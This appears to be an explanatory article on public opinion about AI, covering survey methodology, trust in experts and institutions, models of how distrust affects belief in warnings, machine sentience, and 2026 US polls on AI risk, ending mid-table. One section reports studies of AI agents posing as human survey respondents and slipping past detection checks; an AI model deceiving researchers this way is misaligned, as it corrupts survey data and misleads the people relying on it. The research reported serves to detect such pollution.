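# Public opinion on AI: trust in experts and institutions, and beliefs about machine sentience and AI risk

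## What the surveys ask, and whose word is in question

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what people who don't build or study the technology believe and feel about it. Polling firms, universities, governments and companies try to measure it, mostly through online surveys. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group. They used a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies spanning 2014 to 2023. More than half of the surveys date from 2022 or 2023. Most of the questions concern AI in general, and the next largest group concerns particular uses, such as medicine or driving.

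Whether a machine could feel anything and whether AI could cause a catastrophe are harder to ask about than the other topics. People can judge a chatbot's usefulness by using it, but they cannot find out that way whether it has feelings, and they cannot examine a catastrophe that has not happened. On both questions they have to rely on others who claim to know, mostly from universities, governments, news organisations and AI companies, which many people distrust. That distrust could lead people to dismiss expert warnings, or it could make AI look more frightening because the people they distrust control it.

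### The terms

Machine sentience is the capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Subjective experience is broader, and a system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. An AI that saw colours but neither liked nor minded anything would have subjective experience but not sentience. Several surveys use the broader term in place of "sentience" or "consciousness", so a yes to one survey's question cannot be treated as a yes to another's.

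AI risk means any kind of harm from AI, from fraud and lost jobs upwards. Extinction risk is the narrower term for questions about human survival. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". This question measures worry rather than estimates of probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly answer "very concerned". Roser (2026), in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, nevertheless treats the question as evidence that people believe in the risk.

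Institutional trust is a person's stated confidence that an institution is competent, honest and acts in the public interest. Social scientists call trust a construct, meaning something they cannot observe and have to infer from answers. A respondent may think an AI company is highly competent but dishonest, and she cannot express that in answer to a single question about "trust". Dreksler and colleagues found that 65% of AI surveys relied on single questions where an index of several would have been more reliable, and that researchers had no settled way of measuring the same construct across studies.

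### Four kinds of elite

Elite institutions are the universities, scientific bodies, governments, major media and leading companies whose members claim authority over what others should believe or do. Surveys and commentators often treat them as a single group. For questions about AI, it helps to separate academic scientists, AI company leaders, governments and the press, because each requires a different kind of trust from the public.

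Academic scientists ask people to accept their judgement on matters of fact, including some on which they disagree, like machine sentience. Company leaders know their systems better than any outsider and profit from selling them. With governments, the issue is more whether officials will control the technology competently and fairly than whether they know the truth. Journalists mostly relay what the others claim, so a reader who distrusts the press may ignore what scientists say. Some people belong to more than one group. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, held posts at both the University of Toronto and Google before he began warning the public about AI.

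A person can trust one of these groups and distrust another, and pollsters get different answers when they ask about each separately. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 67% of respondents lacked confidence in how the government handles AI and 59% lacked confidence in how companies handle it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). When pollsters ask only about "experts" or "institutions", they cannot tell which group respondents had in mind.

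### Who answers

In a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from the population, which lets them estimate how far off the result is likely to be. Pew Research Center mails letters to random addresses from the US Postal Service's list, inviting one adult in each household to join a standing panel that answers surveys online or by phone. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew sampled 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 answered. The response rate was 3%, counting everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out.

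Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts double. Weighting works only for characteristics that pollsters can measure and compare with official figures, and censuses don't measure distrust of institutions.

The margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3 percentage points for a result near 50% in a sample of 1,000. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. The formula gives 1.4 points for Pew's 5,119 respondents, but Pew reports 1.6 because it also accounts for weighting. In a subgroup of 250 people, the margin is about 6 points, so small gaps between groups such as young Democrats and young Republicans are often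 due to chance.

People join an opt-in panel by signing up, perhaps through an advert or a paid-survey website, and they may differ from everyone else in unknown ways. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked three opt-in samples and three probability panels the same questions, surveying almost 30,000 adults in all, and checked the answers against government data on 28 measures such as voting and health. Its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, gives an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

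Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In December 2023 one reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center put the same statement to its own panel a month later and got 3%. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward, tend to answer yes, and may claim to be young so as to qualify. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

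Such people distort estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a belief that 50% of the public holds comes out at 52.5%, while a belief that 3% holds comes out at nearly 8%. Estimates of unusual opinions, such as the belief that chatbots are already suffering, are prone to this error. Roser therefore used only probability samples when comparing American polls on AI. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 18% of surveys had probability samples.

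Probability panels also make errors. All three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples did better, with two of them within a point. Pew concluded that its methods still attract too many politically and civically engaged people. If disengaged people are also more distrustful, which is plausible, even the best polls probably miss some of the distrust that matters here. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of a poll's accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of survey. Their warning is fair, but it does not make opt-in estimates of rare beliefs or of young people's views reliable.

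### How wording changes the answer

Whether pollsters offer a middle option changes the headline result. Roser notes that 37% of respondents to Pew's June 2026 survey chose the middle answer, and would have had to pick a side or skip the question if Pew had not offered it. Reporters can also mislead by leaving out the middle answer. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% judged risks and benefits equal. A report giving only the first two figures would show two pessimists for every optimist and omit the largest group.

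Questions that offer "agree" and "disagree" as the choices are prone to agreement bias, the tendency of people who are unsure or have no opinion to say yes. Pew used that format for the Holocaust question only to match the earlier poll. The risk of bias is greater for questions about machine sentience, because so many respondents will be unsure. More people should say that AI could one day have feelings when asked whether they agree with that statement than when asked to choose between "could" and "could not".

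People mean different things by "AI." When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 what technology the term first brought to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Those two groups are judging different things when a pollster asks whether AI might have feelings or kill people. Changes in question wording also make trends harder to interpret. Pew's 2021 question on concern and excitement referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew later shortened the phrase but reported the results as one series.

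Many people have never considered whether a machine could suffer, yet they will usually answer when asked. The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its surveys, and 12% of respondents in 2022 claimed to know at least a fair amount about the fictitious candidate. According to one account in political science, people average over whatever considerations are in their minds when they answer. If so, a preceding question about killer robots or a beloved pet could change their answer. Pollsters can offer "don't know" as an option, but only 11% of the questions in the AI database included it. Without that option, uncertainty can go unrecorded. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) uses "no answer" both for telephone respondents who volunteer that they don't know and for those who refuse.

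### AI agents that fill in surveys

Opt-in panels now face a newer kind of false respondent, the AI agent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that completed surveys on its own with coherent, plausible answers and got past the checks meant to catch it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the large survey platform Prolific, objected in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood had shown only that an agent can complete one survey from a link, which is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that watches its members over time.

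In January and February 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested AI agents that need little skill to set up (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, published September 2026). They used a survey about AI that 3,242 Americans had taken on Prolific. Respondents typed five associations with "artificial intelligence", rated their trust in AI and three related things from 0 to 10, and explained one of the ratings. Each of nine agent set-ups then took the survey 40 times, under instructions to answer as a person of a given age and sex. Three set-ups ran freely downloadable models on a desktop computer, so the only cost was electricity. The other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

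Every agent set-up failed at least one detection check, but no single check caught them all. Only one set-up regularly disclosed that it was using AI. Typed answers separated agents from people best, while ratings, including those of trust in AI, separated them poorly. Part of this difference comes from the researchers' distance measure, which adds up differences over 1,024 numbers for each text but uses only one number for each rating, so the text distances are automatically larger. Averaged over the 1,024 numbers, the typical gap was about half to two thirds of a standard deviation. Still, a single rating contains too little information to identify a fake respondent, and most opinion polls collect ratings.

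In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran five tests for AI agents on seven platforms. The share of respondents failing at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some failures will be humans pasting text, so the 41% does not measure the share of AI agents. Respondents who failed rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than those who passed, with average ratings of 2.47 and 1.04, so their answers shifted the survey's result on that question.

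Humans who get help from a chatbot seem to be a smaller problem. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. They found assistance in 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. They could not see whether workers used other chatbots. Of the assisted submissions, 55% included AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes.

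Probability panels are better protected against cheating, mainly because people cannot sign themselves up. Pew Research Center estimates in its *Q&A* that someone with five fake accounts could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, while someone cheating on Pew's own panel could make $22. Pew has an interest in this comparison because it runs its own panel, but the financial incentive to cheat on opt-in surveys is real.

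### What a study can show about cause

A poll shows how many people choose an answer at a given time, and a series of polls shows whether that number changes, but neither shows why. If worry about AI rises in the same year that trust in government falls, something else may have caused both.

A correlation in a single survey has the same weakness. If people who distrust the government also fear AI more, distrust may have caused the fear, or people who already feared AI may have lost faith in a government that failed to restrain it. Party, education or general pessimism could produce both attitudes. The survey itself could also produce the correlation, since a respondent who says yes to everything will agree that officials lie and that AI is dangerous. Researchers can adjust statistically for the factors they measured, but not for those they overlooked. They can also question the same people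 repeatedly to see which attitude changes first.

An experiment randomly assigns participants to see different things. Pew Research Center does this in an ordinary poll when it randomly assigns panel members to one of two questionnaire forms. The two groups differ only by chance, so if the forms word a question differently, a large gap in the answers must come from the wording. To study trust, a researcher can show everyone the same warning about AI, attributing it to a university scientist for half of them and to a company executive for the rest. But researchers can't randomly assign people a settled distrust of governments. An experimenter who spends five minutes lowering someone's confidence in scientists produces something milder, and perhaps shorter-lived, than the distrust people bring to a poll.

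## How distrust could raise or lower belief in expert warnings

Distrust of elite institutions could affect beliefs about AI in at least five ways. The simplest involves deference, which means adopting a belief because a trusted expert holds it. People who trust scientists less will take less notice of their warnings. Suspicion of motive also weakens a warning, because people think the speaker gains something from alarm, such as publicity or power. Distrust of those who control AI strengthens a warning, since a dangerous technology is more dangerous in careless hands. Elite cues, which are signals from prominent figures or parties about which view their followers should hold, can push belief in either direction. And people who believe that institutions conceal what they know may take official calm as a sign that something is wrong.

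Each of these routes should produce a different pattern in survey data. If deference matters most, people with little trust in scientists should worry less than others about whatever scientists warn of, and more than others about whatever scientists call safe. If suspicion of motive matters, the public should discount an executive's warning more than a professor's. If people fear AI because of who controls it, worry should rise with distrust of companies and governments, and trust in scientists should matter much less. If people follow party cues, a gap should open between parties once prominent politicians take sides. If people believe the risks are being concealed, official reassurance should either fail to reduce their worry or increase it.

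### Deference and suspicion of motive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show how much a warning should change a listener's belief in a danger. The listener starts with the odds of danger, which are 1 to 9 for a 10% chance, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if there is no danger.

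Suppose the listener thinks there is a chance *t* that a source is competent and honest. Such a source warns with probability *a* if the danger is real and *b* if it is not. Any other source warns with probability *c* either way, because the truth has no bearing on what an ignorant or dishonest speaker claims. Then:

likelihood ratio = [*t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*c*] / [*t*·*b* + (1 − *t*)·*c*]

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the listener's belief starts at 10%, with *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5. If she gives the source an 80% chance of being competent and honest, the ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, and her belief rises to about 34%. If she gives it a 20% chance, the ratio is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, and her belief rises to only about 13%, so deference makes a difference of about 21 percentage points.

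Suspicion about a source's motives affects belief through *c*, the chance that a dishonest source would warn. If a listener thinks dishonest sources rarely warn, perhaps because warnings frighten customers away, her belief reaches about 22% with *c* = 0.1, even at *t* = 0.2. If she thinks they nearly always warn, because alarm increases sales, her belief reaches only 12% with *c* = 0.9 and the same *t*. A company's warning can therefore persuade people who don't trust the company, as long as they think the warning hurts the company.

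*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) presents a model of persuasion with separate terms for a speaker's expertise, the strength of their bias and its direction. In the model, a claim that runs against the speaker's bias persuades more than one that serves it. Young and de‐Wit tested this on 145 British participants, who read dialogues in which one character told another about a speaker's claim concerning a government policy. The speaker was either the head of a policy institute or a construction worker, and supported the government, the opposition or neither. Participants then judged what the second character should believe. In all 12 conditions, the average answer was within 10 points out of 100 of the model's prediction. The dialogues were set in a fictional country to keep participants' own politics out of their answers. People can evidently reason this way, but they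 may not do so about a company they already dislike.

Commentators disagree about what AI companies gain from alarm. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the harsher charge that executives talk about future threats to draw attention away from present harm. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited access to its Mythos model because it was skilled at finding software flaws. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, and OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own.

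Some facts count against the marketing explanation. Fast Company suggests that the warnings may be hurting the companies, given how negative public opinion has become. Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who also had AI to sell, publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. However, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in The Straits Times, cites research going back to the 1940s in which speakers became more persuasive by admitting weaknesses in their own case. If so, even a warning that seems to hurt a company may help it, and a listener who knows this should raise her *c* again. Pollsters have asked the public whether company leaders mean their warnings.

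Trust matters less when a listener can check the evidence. Anthropic backed its warning about Mythos with evidence of previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which software makers could confirm without trusting Anthropic. Nobody can confirm a warning about extinction in that way, so belief in it depends more on trust in the speaker.

### When experts reassure, and when warnings backfire

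In the formula above, distrust can remove a warning's effect but cannot reverse it. As *t* falls to zero, the ratio falls to 1 and the listener's belief stays at 10%. Distrust also weakens reassurance. If a listener takes a source's failure to warn as reassurance, then with *c* = 0.5 her belief drops from 10% to about 2% when *t* is 0.8, but only to about 7% when *t* is 0.2. So distrustful people should be less worried than trusting people when experts warn, and more worried when experts reassure. Experts on AI do both, so the prediction for a given person depends partly on which experts she has heard.

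A warning lowers belief only if the listener thinks the source tends to assert the opposite of the truth. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models that differ on whether this is possible. Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable source as a coin toss. Olsson and Angere allow for sources worse than a coin toss, so a used-car dealer's praise for one of two cars can count as evidence for the other.

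Participants rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. One claim was that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable speakers, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the ratings by 1.8 points. Unreliable ones, such as a drug addict, lowered them by 0.7, and by 1.7 in a replication. That result favours Olsson and Angere, though not decisively. Participants may have rated the claim higher at first simply because it appeared in a university questionnaire, then lowered their ratings when they learned the source. The contrast between speakers is also much cruder than any in the debate about AI.

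A warning can also change the listener's opinion of the speaker. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) illustrates this with a text message asking for money. People worry about a relative who sends it but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. For example, if a listener puts the danger at 10%, she might think a competent, honest source has an 18% chance of warning, compared with 50% for any other source. A warning then lowers her trust in the source from 80% to 59%. If she instead thinks dishonest sources have only a 10% chance of warning, her trust rises to 88%.

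Collins and colleagues found some evidence that people trust a speaker less after hearing an unexpected claim. Such claims lowered the speaker's rated reliability by 1.1 points out of 10 in one experiment, but by only 0.2 in the replication, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. If the effect is real, some people who distrust scientists will have started to because the warnings sounded absurd.

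### A test with climate science

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested whether a message about expert agreement changes beliefs partly by changing how people see the experts. Campaigners often tell the public that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A listener might conclude that the scientists are skilled enough to have found the truth, or that they are biased and defending one another.

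The researchers randomly assigned 2,545 Americans, a sample that closely matched the population, to three groups. A control group of 847 went straight to the main questions, 837 first read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, and 861 first read about the institutional constraints on bias in the field. Everyone then imagined five levels of agreement among climate scientists (50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%) and rated their own belief in human-caused climate change at each level, from 0 to 100. They also rated the skill and bias of scientists who accept climate change and of those who deny it. Skill meant the likelihood that an unbiased scientist could work out the truth, and bias meant the likelihood that a scientist would take a position regardless of the evidence.

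In the control group, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. On average, greater agreement made the scientists who accept climate change seem both more skilled and more biased, with perceived skill rising by 0.15 points per point of agreement and perceived bias by 0.11. The researchers' statistical model attributed 45% of the total effect on belief to these changed perceptions, mainly of skill. The share was 40% in a further sample of 521 people and 9% in another of 1,446, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign the perceptions, and participants who tend to push every slider upwards would produce some of the same pattern.

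For 26% of participants, greater agreement among scientists lowered belief on average. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief, but this is weak evidence that near-unanimity made them suspicious. The average trend implies a rise of only half a point over that step, so random variation alone would lead almost half of participants to lower their belief. Changes in the perceived skill of climate scientists predicted whether agreement lowered belief, while demographics and prior trust in university scientists did not. Most surveys ask about trust in scientists in general, so they may miss the judgements that matter when people hear a particular warning.

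The paragraph on history raised belief by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4) and the perceived skill of scientists who accept climate change by 2.1. The paragraph on institutions probably raised perceived skill by 1.9 but had no clear effect on belief. Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much, even though the one on institutions was about bias. Doubts about scientists' competence seem easier to change than suspicions about their motives, at least with a single paragraph.

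The climate result applies only loosely to AI. Climate scientists largely agree with each other, climate change is not a commercial product, and the participants responded in one sitting to levels of agreement that they had to imagine. Experiments with messages about AI are more directly relevant.

### Distrust of those in control

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that public conflicts over hazards come from distrust of the people who analyse and manage them, not from ignorance or irrationality. Such distrust can raise someone's estimate of the risk from AI even if they have heard no warning. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a 20% risk of disaster if careless people control it and a 2% risk if careful people do. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that careless people will control it should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%.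 Someone who thinks the chance is 80% should put it at 16.4%, even though the two agree about the technology itself.

In 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave much the same diagnosis of AI's unpopularity. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of planning to harm them, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). Anthropic would benefit if the problem were the industry's reputation rather than its products, but his diagnosis could still be right.

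Research on nuclear power fits the idea that distrust can make people see more risk. *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, a survey of people living near a Chinese plant, cites Swiss and other European studies in which people with more trust saw less risk. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes more cautiously that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

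Tang, Wei and Ren (2026), in *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, argue that trust matters most when some people bear a risk that others control. Extinction risk from AI is an extreme example, because nobody can opt out. The paper also separates trust in an institution's competence from trust in its integrity. The warning formula combines the two in *t*, since an ignorant expert and a lying one are equally useless as sources. But people may not find incompetence and dishonesty equally frightening in those who control the risk. A company that is very good at building AI and has bad intentions could alarm people more than one that can't get its products to work.

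### Party cues and suspected concealment

A person can adopt her party's view of AI because it marks her side, without having any opinion about whether the party's leaders understand AI. Party can also affect how credible a claim seems. Young and de‐Wit cite a meta-analysis in which partisans found political claims more credible when their own side made them. They also report that after *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, Republicans who learned of the endorsement came to see the journal as more biased.

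General distrust of institutions doesn't predict whether people believe expert warnings about AI until politicians take positions. On extinction risk, politicians have sent mixed signals. Critics on the left popularised the argument that talk of doomsday serves the AI industry, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of it. If the parties do split, either side's supporters could end up believing the warnings more, and people who follow politics closely are likely to change their views first.

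Suspicion of concealment is harder to interpret. In Chapman University's *What Aren't They Telling Us?* (2016), more than 40% of Americans agreed that the government was concealing what it knew about global warming, and a similar share agreed about extraterrestrials. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated both figures. The global warming item also doesn't show what people thought the government was hiding, since some may have suspected that warming was worse than officials admitted and others that it was a hoax. A question about whether the government is concealing what it knows about AI would be ambiguous in the same way.

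AI attracts this kind of suspicion because, as RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) points out, it comes mostly from large technology companies and governments, which many people already distrust. Tang and colleagues add that distrust can make ordinary scientific uncertainty look like concealment. If officials admit that they don't know how dangerous AI is, a suspicious listener may think they know and are hiding it.

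Under Bayes' rule, an official denial can even raise a listener's belief in a danger. Suppose she thinks officials would deny a real danger with 90% probability, to prevent panic, but would issue a denial with only 60% probability if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a denial raises her belief in the danger from 10% to about 14%. If the same officials warned her, she might take the warning as an admission and believe it more readily than a trusting person would expect.

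### Combining the routes

A person can distrust those who warn about AI, those who control it, both or neither. The table combines the two illustrative calculations. It takes the estimate based on control as the starting belief, then updates it on the warning, with *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5.

| | Controllers probably careful (20% chance of carelessness) | Controllers probably careless (80% chance) |
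|---|---|---|
| Trusts whoever warns (*t* = 0.8) | 21% | 47% |
| Distrusts whoever warns (*t* = 0.2) | 8% | 21% |

The person who trusts everyone and the person who trusts no one both end up at 21%. A pollster who asked only about trust in "institutions" would compare these two and might conclude that trust has nothing to do with fear of AI, even though it strongly affects that fear in both directions. Separate questions are worth asking because *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in government, in industry and in AI itself are measurably distinct.

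The tie depends on the numbers chosen. If careless controllers bring a 12% risk and careful ones 8%, the trusting person ends at 31% and the distrustful one at 15%. If the original risks stand but even good experts can barely tell whether the danger is real (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4), the trusting person ends at 8% and the distrustful one at 18%. Nobody knows which values are right, and they probably differ between countries and groups. Theory therefore leaves open whether distrust raises or lowers belief overall, and only data can settle it.

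### Machine sentience

The routes work differently for the question of whether a machine can feel. Distrust of those in control mostly doesn't matter here, because a careless company is no more likely than a careful one to have built a machine that suffers. Carelessness would, however, affect how such a machine fared.

People also have less reason to defer to experts on machine sentience. Experts disagree about it, and Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, expects them to have less influence on the public if they remain divided. It is also doubtful that anyone is competent in the sense the formula requires. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a well-trusted expert who declares a system sentient raises a listener's belief from 10% to only 13%, and a distrusted one raises it to 11%. If most people see the experts this way, surveys should find that trust in scientists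 is only weakly related to beliefs about sentience. Later events are also unlikely to prove the experts right or wrong, so people cannot use a track record to decide whom to believe.

Distrust of companies can lead people to doubt both claims and denials of AI sentience, because a company may seem to gain from either. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes "strategic pretence", in which a company hints that its chatbot has feelings in order to attract users, while remaining ready to retract the suggestion. Its example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers imply in their promotion that it has feelings but state on another page that it "is not a sentient being". Tech Policy Press' *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* accuses companies of having selfish reasons to claim forms of consciousness for their products, and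 warns that such claims would make it harder to hold the companies accountable. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* counters that companies have little commercial reason to build conscious AI, since most of their revenue comes from businesses that want machines for work.

Caviola notes that developers, policymakers and consumers would all have an incentive not to acknowledge AI sentience if doing so were expensive, for example because sentient systems would need rest or rights. He warns of "AI silencing", in which developers suppress signs of sentience in their systems. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) grants that companies may train chatbots to deny consciousness for respectable reasons, such as believing the denial to be accurate. It still recommends that they stop training systems to issue flat denials and publish any training incentives that bias what a system reports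 about itself.

Two people who distrust AI companies equally could reach opposite conclusions about whether chatbots have feelings. One might hear a chatbot talk about its feelings and dismiss it as marketing, while the other might hear a chatbot deny having feelings and conclude that the company trained it to hide them. A survey that measured only trust in AI companies would miss this difference.

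## National polls on AI and its risks

Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, those shares were 52% and 9%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

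Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 survey (38%) and the 2023 survey (52%), and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so the arrival of capable chatbots is the obvious explanation, though the trend alone doesn't prove it.

Other pollsters have found more movement in the past year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Part of that rise probably came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Pew's question may miss some of this change because people who are already more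 concerned than excited have no stronger answer to give.

Many people use AI despite public worry about its effects. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter used them daily. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, 31% an equal mix, and 13% were unsure. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Among all adults, 30% said using chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said it hurt.

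Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a February Pew poll, 63% said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. Respondents could also say they weren't sure, and 16% did. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

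### Five polls and the middle answer

Roser compared five probability-sample polls from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The five are the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac polls, one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and one by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH published ABC's account of the Ipsos poll as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

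The last column of the table shows the share of negative answers among people who took a side, excluding those who chose a middle answer or had no opinion.

| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good in general | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |
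| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 62% |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 58% |

When polls offered a middle answer, between a third and a half of respondents chose it, and few gave a positive one. The Gallup and Ipsos questions are similar enough for a rough calculation. If Americans held the same views in May and October, removing the middle answer added 18 points to the negative side and 33 to the positive side. Roughly two thirds of the people in the middle would then lean towards a good opinion of AI if they had to choose a side.

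Pew's ratio of nearly six worried people to one enthusiast exaggerates how one-sided opinion is, but the 57% to 42% split in the Ipsos poll doesn't show how mild most of the approval is. Only 2% of Ipsos respondents called AI "extremely" good for society, while 17% called it extremely bad. Asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad.

Quinnipiac's March poll measured excitement and concern about AI separately. It found that 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% felt both. Pew asks such people to say which feeling is stronger or to place themselves in the middle.

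### Human survival

Estimates of how many Americans fear for human survival vary even more with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In an Ipsos poll conducted less than two weeks later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

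Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the 38% alone is close to the Ipsos result. Quinnipiac also asked about concern rather than likelihood, and its question used the words "could potentially", so even people who think extinction improbable could say they were concerned.

Questions about likelihood produce lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a September Politico poll that offered several degrees of risk, 17% chose the strongest, that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (The Blaze, 2026, *Poll*).

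A March 2026 YouGov survey of an opt-in panel, which did not name AI in the question, found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. The 41% should include everyone worried that AI will end humanity, as well as people who fear nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so it should be higher than Quinnipiac's figure. Instead it is 32 points lower, most likely because YouGov asked about something that *will* happen, though the six months between the polls and the different kinds of sample may also have contributed.

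Concern about human survival predates the events of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 survey of 1,001 people in which about three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI, commissioned the survey from YouGov. The phrase "could eventually" is as easy to agree with as Quinnipiac's "could potentially", and the two polls' results are nearly the same.

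The polls indicate that most Americans do not rule out a threat to human survival from AI, and that roughly a quarter to a third consider it likely or serious. Respondents were not asked to estimate the probability as a number.

### How extinction ranks among other worries

Ipsos also asked about other risks from the growth of AI, which makes it possible to compare them without a change of wording. Extinction came well below the rest:

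| Possible consequence | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
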